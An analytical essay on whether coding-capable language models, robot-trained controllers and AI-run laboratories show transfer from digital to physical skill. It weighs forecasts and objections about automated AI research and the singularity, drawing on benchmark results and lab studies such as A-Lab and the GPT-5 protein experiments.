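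Language models that rank higher at coding also tend to rank higher at robot control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the average scores of 21 language models on 13 coding benchmarks with their ratings on robot tests, and finds a rank correlation of 0.81. Playground expected this because the models control robots by writing code. But the correlation cannot show that learning to code caused the skill with robots, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

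GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are exceptions. In Playground's ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 190 points higher. Those figures imply that Fable is better at coding, but Astra is better with robots, both in Playground's ratings and in the humanoid test.

Language models now hold the top two places in these ratings, ahead of every dedicated robot controller, but they are far from practical. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and it takes about half an hour and $115 per completed task.

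### Robots trained on robot data

A model can also learn physical skills by imitating recordings of a robot that someone has operated by remote control hundreds of times. By adding more demonstrations, the company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The designer of a set of household challenges for robots, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, had thought both tasks would require a sense of touch. A lack of information about force is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, provided that the training shows what successful movements look like.

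The most prominent recent example is a vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long they took. If the figure applies to each bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly about two-thirds of the time.

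One model kept track of the job and another moved the arms and hands. HomeBody divides the work in much the same way, but here the model that moves the hands is the more impressive of the two. The task requires reliable motor skill with a few kinds of parts in a setting that engineers know well. It requires little method and only a narrow model of the domain, so the 96% here and the 61% in the humanoid test measure nearly opposite things.

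The new model's gains on other tasks also suggest that robot training supplies motor skill. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it succeeded 93% of the time at closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while an earlier model scored 0% on both. Any language model can describe these everyday actions. Moving to a different body still requires new recordings, though not many. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), an on-device model from the previous generation needed a few hours of data to adapt to a new robot.

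*VLM4VLA* found that the models that answered questions best did not reliably make the best robot controllers, which casts doubt on how much such a controller's skill comes from the general ability of the model it is built on.

### Whether general ability explains Astra's progress

Astra looks like a counterexample to that finding, but only if OpenAI did not train it on robots. 机器之心 describes it as controlling robot arms without special robot training. The people who connected it to the arms did no such training, but OpenAI may have done some beforehand. The company has returned to robotics and plans to build humanoids, and the person who posted the painting of the bridge works on robotics there. Playground suspects that the leading companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robot use, though it grants that its public results cannot show whether they have.

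A third possible explanation, between general ability and robot data, is practice with 3D design. Williams points out that OpenAI presented Astra as much better at operating a computer and at 3D modelling, with examples such as a car transmission built in design software. Practice at placing parts precisely in a virtual space could plausibly help a model place a gripper in a real one. Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit from spatial training, but Astra, unlike their small controllers, can reason about where an object is before moving. If this explanation is right, Astra's skill did transfer directly from digital to physical work, but it came from 3D design rather than from writing algorithms.

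Better coding alone has recently brought much less improvement in controlling robots. The average coding percentile in Playground's comparison rose from 64 to 84 between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the robot rating rose by 70 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by about 1.5. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies those odds by about six.

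## AI systems that run laboratory experiments

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The machines usually move samples along planned routes between fixed instruments, so the software needs hardly any motor skill, but it needs a model of the chemistry and the ability to learn from slow, noisy results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes are also more serious than in a chat window, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce material.

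### A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. For its best-known run, in 2023, people gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Algorithms trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients, robots mixed and heated them, and software identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If a recipe failed, another algorithm could propose a new one. In 17 days A-Lab attempted 58 compounds, and its creators reported that it made 41, which they described as novel.

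A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, so each compound produces its own series of peaks. But if two metals in the crystal swap places at random, most of the peaks hardly move, so the two arrangements are hard to tell apart. In the calculations behind A-Lab's list, every element had its own place. In 2024, a group led by the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave reanalysed the published patterns and argued that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which elements share places. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

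Two hypotheses predicted almost the same data, as with the two lamps. The software checked whether a pattern fitted the target, but a chemist who knew that those metals often share sites in a crystal would also have checked the disordered compound. Reading the instrument correctly took knowledge of chemistry that the software lacked.

According to Chemistry World, one of A-Lab's creators acknowledged that people would have done this analysis better and said the laboratory still needed a human in the loop. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 correction to the original paper. The correction counts 57 attempted compounds and 40 reported successes, one fewer of each than the original. It upholds 36 of those successes, calls the other four inconclusive, and narrows "novel" to mean new to the platform that made the predictions, which is largely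 a concession that the materials were not new to science.

A-Lab is still running. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), Dara, a newer program that considers several possible explanations for a pattern, does the first reading of the lab's X-ray patterns. Language models can also interpret data from some instruments well. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent interpreted mass spectrometry data and flagged failed experiments, and organic chemists confirmed its readings.

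### OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiments

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins by adding DNA to the contents of broken-open cells. The mixture has many interacting ingredients, so it is difficult to improve by reasoning alone. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 used an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to search for a cheaper mixture.

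The researchers chose the goal of making a fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a standard test, at the lowest cost per gram. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Robots dispensed the liquids, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed. A program then sent the protein yields back to the model. The system completed six rounds in six months. The whole run covered about 36,000 mixtures, of which the paper counts 29,527 in the six rounds. The best mixture produced the protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 another group had reported.

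Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. When copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, GPT-5's notes recorded this, but staff solved the problem by reformulating some of the stock solutions. After the third round, they changed the DNA, improved the preparation of the cell extract, and gave the model internet access, tools for data analysis and the other group's paper. Performance then jumped, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the model.

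Some of the saving came from settings that the model did not control. Cell extract and DNA account for over 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture. Ginkgo's robots added a fixed amount of each, 17% less extract and 42% less DNA than in that mixture. By the paper's figures, this change alone would have achieved roughly half of the reported reduction, bringing the cost to about $565 per gram at an unchanged yield. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for this part of the saving, because the yield rose by 27% even though its mixtures contained less of both.

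The headline figure also depends on manual work by staff, who measured it in small tubes. The winning mixture produced about ten times as much protein there as in the robots' plates, probably because it got more oxygen. Staff compared their result with the other group's published one and did not test the two mixtures side by side. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

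Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed over the six rounds had fundamental flaws. In one, an error in converting units left every test mixture without most of its ingredients. But it was hard to tell which designs were good before running them. In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs, and its scores did not clearly match the results.

Smith and colleagues believe that experiments on this scale would have been impossible without a language model. However, the robots provided the scale, and the study did not compare the model's plate designs with those of an ordinary optimisation program. Such a report shows that a loop between a model and a laboratory can work in at least one place, but readers can't tell from it how often such loops work, because a team whose loop failed has little reason to publish.

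### A model that tested its own predictions

In the best documented newer case, *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo gave GPT-5.5 control of experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The researchers chose the material, allowed 18 experiments and set the goal of a well-ordered crystal, measured by the ratio of two X-ray peaks. The model could change only the growth temperature, from 200 to 750 °C in steps of 10. Machines grew and measured each film without human help, and the model received the X-ray data and an electron microscope image after every experiment.

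Before each experiment, the researchers required GPT-5.5 to state a hypothesis and predict the ratio. They also made it alternate between temperatures it predicted would work and ones it predicted would fail. The measurements supported 15 of its predictions and refuted three.

| Temperature | Prediction | Measured ratio | The model's revised view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | Close to the best | 0.001 | The best temperature is below 600 °C |
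| 700 °C | Failure | 35.6 | Order appears above a threshold between 600 and 700 °C |
| 650 °C | Failure | 54.9 | The threshold is between 600 and 650 °C |

The highest ratio was 61.6, at 670 °C, and later failures at 620 and 630 °C placed the threshold between 630 and 650 °C. GPT-5.5's prior knowledge had pointed to the wrong temperature, and its first explanation of the failure sent it in the wrong direction. Both errors were plausible, and only measurements could expose them. The two most useful surprises came from experiments that the model expected to fail and might never have run if the researchers had not required them.

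Programming skill contributed directly. The laboratory started with no analysis software, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program to find the two peaks. It then noticed bright particles in the first microscope image and had a second program written to count them. The resulting values agreed with the researchers' manual analysis. The particles helped GPT-5.5 distinguish two kinds of failed film that looked the same by the X-ray measure, although it could not determine what the particles were made of.

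The search was easy. Testing every third temperature from 200 °C upwards would have taken 19 experiments and landed in the best range, 650 to 690 °C, twice. An ordinary optimisation program had already found the best condition on the same equipment. Unlike that program, GPT-5.5 also wrote a readable account of where the process works and where it fails, with the evidence for each claim. But it judged its own predictions. It also tried each temperature only once, so the differences within the best range may be noise. Takahara and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5 and the optimisation program under matched conditions.

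### Chemists and a model on the same robot

A team at the University of Liverpool compared large language models with people rather than with an optimisation program. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) describes a search for a mixture that releases as much hydrogen as possible under light. The team chose this aim and a list of 25 possible ingredients. A mobile robot carried 16 vials at a time between machines that filled, lit and tested them.

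OpenAI's GPT-5.1 designed the first 23 batches. Four chemists then used those results to design ten more, and the model did the same in each of two separate runs. The researchers retested the best recipe from each set of ten 15 times.

| Who designed the last ten batches | Hydrogen (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second run | 103 | 15 |

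The chemists' lead over the second run is too large to be chance, but their lead over the first could be. They had also benefited from the model's 23 batches, so the two sides didn't start with the same information. The comparison covers only one team of chemists and one task, so it doesn't show whether models can replace chemists in general. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-5.1.

Some of GPT-5.1's mistakes were in chemistry. It treated a platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass, and it repeated this error in most of the fresh starts where it tried the calculation. Other mistakes came from poor memory, which had also held back GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3. Late in its first run, GPT-5.1 lost track of the best amount of platinum and returned to a recipe that had been best under earlier conditions.

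GPT-5.1 also received less information than the chemists. When a sample produced a lot of hydrogen, the gas overloaded the detector and the peak on the chart split in two. The chemists could see the split and shortened the exposure to light from 60 minutes to 15. The model received only the area under each peak, so it could not detect the problem.

Adding a detergent also made the catalyst's particles, mostly tens of nanometres across, gather into clumps of several thousand. The chemists noticed a change in the mixture that the model could not detect, so they tried two related detergents outside the competition. Both worked at least as well, and one produced 16% more hydrogen. The model received only one number per vial, so better reasoning would not have revealed the split peak or the clumping. A picture might have revealed them, as the microscope images did for GPT-5.5.

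### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

In these laboratories, robots or experienced staff handled the material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a preregistered trial that randomly assigned people without laboratory experience to work with language models or with only the internet. Both groups attempted the same five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and access to the models made no significant difference to how many did.

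*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The comparison with the laboratory trial is rough because the tasks and participants differed. So few people finished in the laboratory trial that it could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results fit the idea that knowing a procedure is not enough to carry it out.

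*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI models' ability to answer questions about a field did not reliably carry over to designing experiments, operating an instrument and analysing the results.

### Ideas, hands and waiting

Coming up with the next experiment was not the slow step in any of the three projects that used a language model. The Liverpool chemists logged under 35 person-hours of thinking for their ten batches over 19 days. In Tokyo, growing the 18 films took 27 hours, not counting measurement, so much of the laboratory's time went to waiting.

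At Ginkgo, manual work and machinery accounted for most of the delay. Six rounds of 20-hour reactions add up to five days, but the project took six months. The rest of the time went to running hundreds of plates, preparing ingredients and fixing the process. A faster model would have shortened the project very little unless it could also have done the staff's work.

Solids are particularly difficult to handle. The Liverpool robot dispensed liquids accurately, but 28% of its powder measurements were off by at least 0.2 milligrams, the increment that the model used in its recipes. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), eight of 24 samples stuck so firmly to their crucibles that the researchers could not analyse them, so those samples could not inform the choice of later experiments.

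These projects may also make coming up with ideas look easier than it is. Chemistry World warns that automated laboratories favour chemistry that is easy to automate, even if the answers researchers need lie elsewhere. People also made the most open-ended decisions before each run, including what to make, which ingredients or conditions to allow, and which measurement would count as success.

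## Whether automated AI research would bring competence in the physical world

The language models in these laboratories used skills they already had. The boldest forecasts about AI depend instead on indirect transfer, in which AI systems would design a new kind of learner that could pick up laboratory work, kitchen work and much else.

### The case for indirect transfer

The argument runs as follows:

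1. AI systems become at least as good at AI research as the best people.
2. Because they are fast and companies can run many copies, they improve learning algorithms much faster than people have.
3. The improvements include a method that learns from about as little experience as a person needs.
4. A robot that uses this method masters physical tasks soon afterwards.

The last step is more plausible than today's clumsy robots make it look. A person operating a robot arm by remote control can use it to insert a key or spread peanut butter, so the arm and its cameras are good enough for those jobs. To do them without an operator, the robot needs a program that turns camera images into the right movements, and finding that program is at least partly an algorithm problem.

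The amount of experience need not be a barrier either. A six-year-old who can fetch a glass of water has been awake for about 26,000 hours, and a thousand robots running day and night would collect as many hours in just over a day. The child had advantages the robots would lack, having started with a brain that evolution had prepared and learned things in a helpful order, such as grasping before pouring. A new learning method would have to make up for the lack of both. But the child shows that learning from this little experience is possible.

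Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out most of these steps in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that vast numbers of automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He expected them to solve robotics too, which he saw as mainly a software problem. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and surpasses people at every cognitive task by about the end of that year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade, though he lists slow experiments and missing data among the things that will limit it.

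Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, still held this view in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He then expects limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away" as progress accelerates. This expectation is the third step of the argument, and the one on which the case for physical competence most depends.

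Not all of these forecasts include physical skill. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that many people in the field combine: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at almost every cognitive task, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after that. Handling objects is not a purely cognitive task, so a system could fit the second claim and still be unable to load a dishwasher. Transforming the world would be harder without that kind of skill.

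### Reed's objection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is what would happen to AI systems that improved themselves inside a datacenter. Their test scores would keep rising, but the skill would not carry over to the world outside. The argument, from May 2026, has four premises:

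1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need in order to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example cannot help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fill the gap.

Reed concludes that in most fields outside coding, superintelligence will require companies to first use AI throughout the economy and collect data from that use. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will come more slowly and more publicly than people expect.

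Reed supports the premise about practice by pointing to how uneven AI's abilities are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. Mechanize says that one engineer builds each environment, spending a week fixing one failure noticed in a leading model. There would be little reason to pay for this work if general skill developed by itself.

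Reed's premise about practice is too strong if it means practice at the exact task. GPT-6 Astra later did very well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It may well have practised on other games, but if so, practice carries over to new tasks further than Reed allows. But practice at answering spatial questions did not improve the performance of the robot arms in *VLM4VLA*.

### Few data and no data

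Reed argues that the existing data are mostly of the wrong kind. For most tasks, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the task. Learning from this is like training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but doesn't play it well. Coding is the main exception, because the text of a program is itself a record of the work.

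Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, producing the training data for AI to learn coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other tasks are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

This is a good description of gripping, pouring and folding, which people rarely put into words. But Reed then moves from "the wrong kind of data" to "no data", and the premise about efficiency holds only when there is no data. A method that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing from zero examples, but it learns a great deal from a few hundred. A company may have almost no data on which drone design would most help Ukraine, which is Reed's own example. But to learn how to pick up a glass, it has recordings from remote-controlled robots and films of human hands, and it can buy a robot and try.

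Reed also gives the poor record on efficiency as a reason for doubt. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the improvement in what models achieve with a given amount of computing to better data rather than better algorithms. If they are right, the third step of the case for indirect transfer requires something that AI research has done little of so far.

### Judging success from inside a datacenter

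Reed gives two reasons why simulation would not help. One is that a system has trouble telling whether it is improving at a task it can't observe. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known set of programming problems. An AI system trying to make its successor better at running restaurants could measure progress only with a test, and the successor might get better at the test without getting better at running restaurants.

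Reed's other argument is an economic one that he associates with Friedrich Hayek. What customers want does not exist as data until they choose, so no simulator can contain it. Reed compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within five minutes the plan has almost nothing to do with the game.

Neither reason weakens the claim about physical skill much. Whether a glass reached the table unbroken does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a camera can usually confirm it. A robot cook would still have to learn what diners like, but chopping an onion does not depend on how other people behave, as trading in a market does. The simulator could still get the physics wrong, which is a more ordinary risk. Reed wrote about intelligence in every domain, from biology to politics, and his argument is strongest where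 success depends on what other people will do.

The argument also assumes a sealed datacenter, which an AI company doesn't have to accept. In a footnote, Reed allows that a company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He counts this as taking part in the economy, and says it would be slow and very expensive. That seems fair, but his objection is then about time and money, and companies such as Google DeepMind have already started spending both.

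### Whether a learning method has to meet its problems in advance

People do well in unfamiliar places because they learn as they go. So the automated researchers would only need to build something that learns quickly once it leaves the datacenter, not master every skill beforehand. Reed anticipates this reply and asks how anyone could perfect such a learning method without a properly diverse range of problems to test it on, as evolution had. He doubts that researchers without such a range could even tell which of two methods was better.

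This is the weakest step in Reed's argument, because learning methods have repeatedly worked on problems their inventors did not have in mind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives two examples. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also generates text and images well. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs and are now useful in many other fields. The robot controllers in *VLM4VLA* are also built on transformers. Evolution is another awkward example for Reed, because it produced a brain that can learn to drive a car and play the piano without selecting for either skill.

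This history only partly supports the argument for indirect transfer, however. The transformer was a general way of using data, but it needed a large new supply when it moved from translation to images, and again when it moved to robots. The third step requires a method whose *efficiency* carries over, so that a system that has learned to master new video games in an hour can also learn to handle wet glasses in an hour. There is no comparable record of efficiency carrying over.

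Patel suggests several tests that could run entirely in software, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one that knows only what people had written by 1700 can work out general relativity. A company could use such tests to select learning methods. But Wolpert's theorem implies that a method can learn fast in some worlds only by assuming something about them. Selecting methods by how well they learn games would favour those that assume an action does the same thing each time and a failed attempt has no lasting consequences, as is true in most games.

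The remedy is to check the best candidates on real robots, and checking takes far fewer trials than learning from scratch. Suppose one method leaves a robot succeeding in 60% of attempts and another in 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of attempts with each method is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 350$$

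At two minutes each, that is about 12 hours on one robot, plus the time the method needs to learn the task first. A company with a few hundred robots could compare many methods in a week. It could not compare millions, as it might in software, so it would rely on software tests to choose which few to try on robots. Those tests may not choose well, since *VLM4VLA* found that general test scores did not reliably predict which models would make good controllers.

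The physical world would probably slow the search for a better learner without preventing it. The length of the delay depends on how well tests that need few resources agree with tests that need many, and nobody has measured this for learning methods of this kind.

### Diminishing returns in different kinds of research

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He attacks the assumption that self-improvement would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures are what one gets if each doubling takes about 58% as long as the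 last:

$$7.5 \times (1 + 0.583 + 0.583^2 + \dots) = \frac{7.5}{1 - 0.583} \approx 18 \text{ months}$$

Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, because growth of this kind usually levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

His main reason for expecting AI to level off is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

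The chip figures are less of a problem for the singularity hypothesis than they appear. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so an eighteen-fold rise means that each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If doubling an AI system's ability also doubled its research speed, the next doubling would take $1.15/2 \approx 57\%$ as long as the last, which is close to Bostrom's model. Diminishing returns would slow this process only if each doubling needed more than twice the research of the last.

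The problem is the assumption that research speeds up in step with ability. Chip research needed factories and machine tools as well as ideas, and drug research needs patients who take the drug for months. Thorstad's objection therefore bears on generality as well as speed. If research that is mostly thinking and computing accelerates while research that has to wait for materials and bodies does not, the system will get further and further ahead in software.

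In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) is more concerned with physical delays than with ideas. He once believed in rapid AI self-improvement, then went into hardware, and now makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and components fail after twenty minutes. A chip takes three months to make, and the cheap boat from China takes three weeks no matter who is waiting. He still expects machines, or a hybrid of machine and human, to succeed humanity in the long run.

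These delays limit how quickly anyone could build a million robots. They matter much less to whether a robot can be skilled, because existing robots could run a better controller as soon as someone wrote it.

### What research agents can do now

Published data partly show how close AI systems are to the first step, matching the best human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) takes its figures from the company's own researchers and the coding agents they give work to. The table gives estimates of how often the agents finished without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

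| Research task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise since March may not be due to ability alone. Such a change could have lowered the agents' scores, because people who trust an agent more will give it harder work, or raised them, because people also learn which tasks aren't worth giving it.

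Agents that succeed on 46% of separate tasks are a long way from automating a project. If a project had five such tasks with independent outcomes, agents would complete all five without help about 2% of the time. In practice a person steps in when something fails, so these figures describe faster research that still involves people. There is other evidence that research has become faster. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

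The gap between 79% and 25% is notable because both tasks are part of AI research, and writing code is supposed to be what these agents do best. Some of the gap must come from the tasks themselves. Spotting a fault in a training run may be easier than writing code that serves millions of users quickly and correctly. Even so, the case for indirect transfer depends on AI research being one skill that machines either have or lack, and the figures suggest it is a collection of skills that they will acquire at different times. Inventing a new way for robots to learn would need most of those skills, including whichever ones machines acquire last.

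Those parts are likely to be the ones that are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a model of AI research with help from Claude Fable 5.2. The model separates two ways a promising result can disappoint. A gain in a small experiment may shrink when researchers repeat it at full scale, and a gain in the full-scale measurements may not make the system any more useful. AI can practise predicting the first because a large training run shows clearly whether the gain holds, but practising the second takes real applications and a good deal of judgment. In the model, AI overtakes top experts in June 2027 if both kinds of judgment improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if judgment about usefulness improves at a sixth of that rate.

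The slower rate is assumed rather than measured, so neither date means much by itself. The twenty-month gap between them is more informative because it shows how much a forecast can depend on a skill that standard tests hardly measure. For a robot, judging usefulness means finding out whether a method that did well in simulation also works in a real kitchen.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" as one way to test AI on research that is harder to check. The organisers give a leading AI agent ample resources and the central question of a machine-learning paper that is not yet public. The people who wrote the original paper then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have read the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question, so they are hard to impress with a paper that only looks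 good. Ordinary reviewers are easier to fool because conferences do not expect them to check every technical detail. AI systems can also produce papers at almost no cost.

The method is biased because the reviewers know that an AI system wrote the paper and have already settled on their own way of answering the question, so they may mark down a good answer that took another approach. Two case studies also cannot show how often agents succeed. But the method does test what an agent does with a question that nobody has divided into tasks, which the success rates at OpenAI do not measure.

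Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives the early answer that AI cannot yet automate AI research as a whole, based on InnovationEval, a new evaluation from Epoch AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published in November, add that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Together, these findings make it hard to say when the answer will change.

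### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used to be a prominent sceptic about fast progress. In a 2025 post from the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. He concluded that big companies weren't using the models more because the models lacked some fundamental abilities, not because managers resisted change.

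Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. They could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began solving open problems of Erdős, and then solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields, but replies that AI research can do without this. He argues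 that a solved problem is useful to mathematicians only if it leads to understanding, whereas an AI company will accept any recipe that improves training, whether or not anyone knows why it works.

That is a good reason to expect AI to do well at much of AI research. The comparison is imperfect because training experiments are noisy and expensive, but Patel points out that one central measure, how well a model predicts text it has not seen, is about as objective as measures get. Cindy Wu, whose objection he discusses, thinks he passes over the hard part, which is turning vague goals into something a system can measure and improve without cheating.

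Patel argues that automating AI research would indirectly improve AI's abilities in every other field. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do his video editor's job, and he describes current models as worse than people at almost everything. Yet GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. If automated research made as much progress in one year as was made between those two models, he expects the resulting AI would be as generally capable as people.

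The comparison with GPT-3 is less reassuring about robots, because companies did not get from GPT-3 to GPT-6 by research on algorithms alone. Patel paid up to about $100,000 in computing for a study of what had improved text prediction between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better architecture. He still finds this somewhat reassuring, because the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, so AI could do it too.

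But filtering works only on data that already exist. The internet held an enormous amount of text to select from, whereas there is no comparable stock of recordings of what fingers feel when a glass begins to slip. If better data explain most of the progress with text, Reed could cite the same study as a reason to think that skill with objects will have to wait until somebody collects the data. Patel would presumably answer that a sufficiently good learner needs far less data, which may be true, but his study is not evidence for it.

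### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has also written about Moravec's paradox, disagrees mainly about the feedback loop. A *software-only singularity* would occur if AI systems kept finding ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data more efficiently, until ten years of progress took about six months. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years because he does not think the evidence supports a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

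Erdil's forecast requires only that better algorithms cannot replace more computing and data on a large enough scale, so he need not deny indirect transfer. Reed and the people he criticises disagree about nearly the same thing in the case of physical skill, but Erdil states his view as a probability and treats the matter as an empirical question.

Nathan Lambert's position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) resembles Erdil's but differs from it. Lambert fully expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that training requires, such as running experiments across thousands of chips. He writes that this will make it much easier to try out ideas but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". He therefore accepts much of the acceleration but doubts that it will produce a new kind of learner. He suggests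 that so many researchers inside the companies disagree with him because engineering is the part of the work they see speeding up.

Erdil's caution about the feedback loop has little to do with pessimism about robots. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He expects these abilities more than a decade before his median date for full automation.
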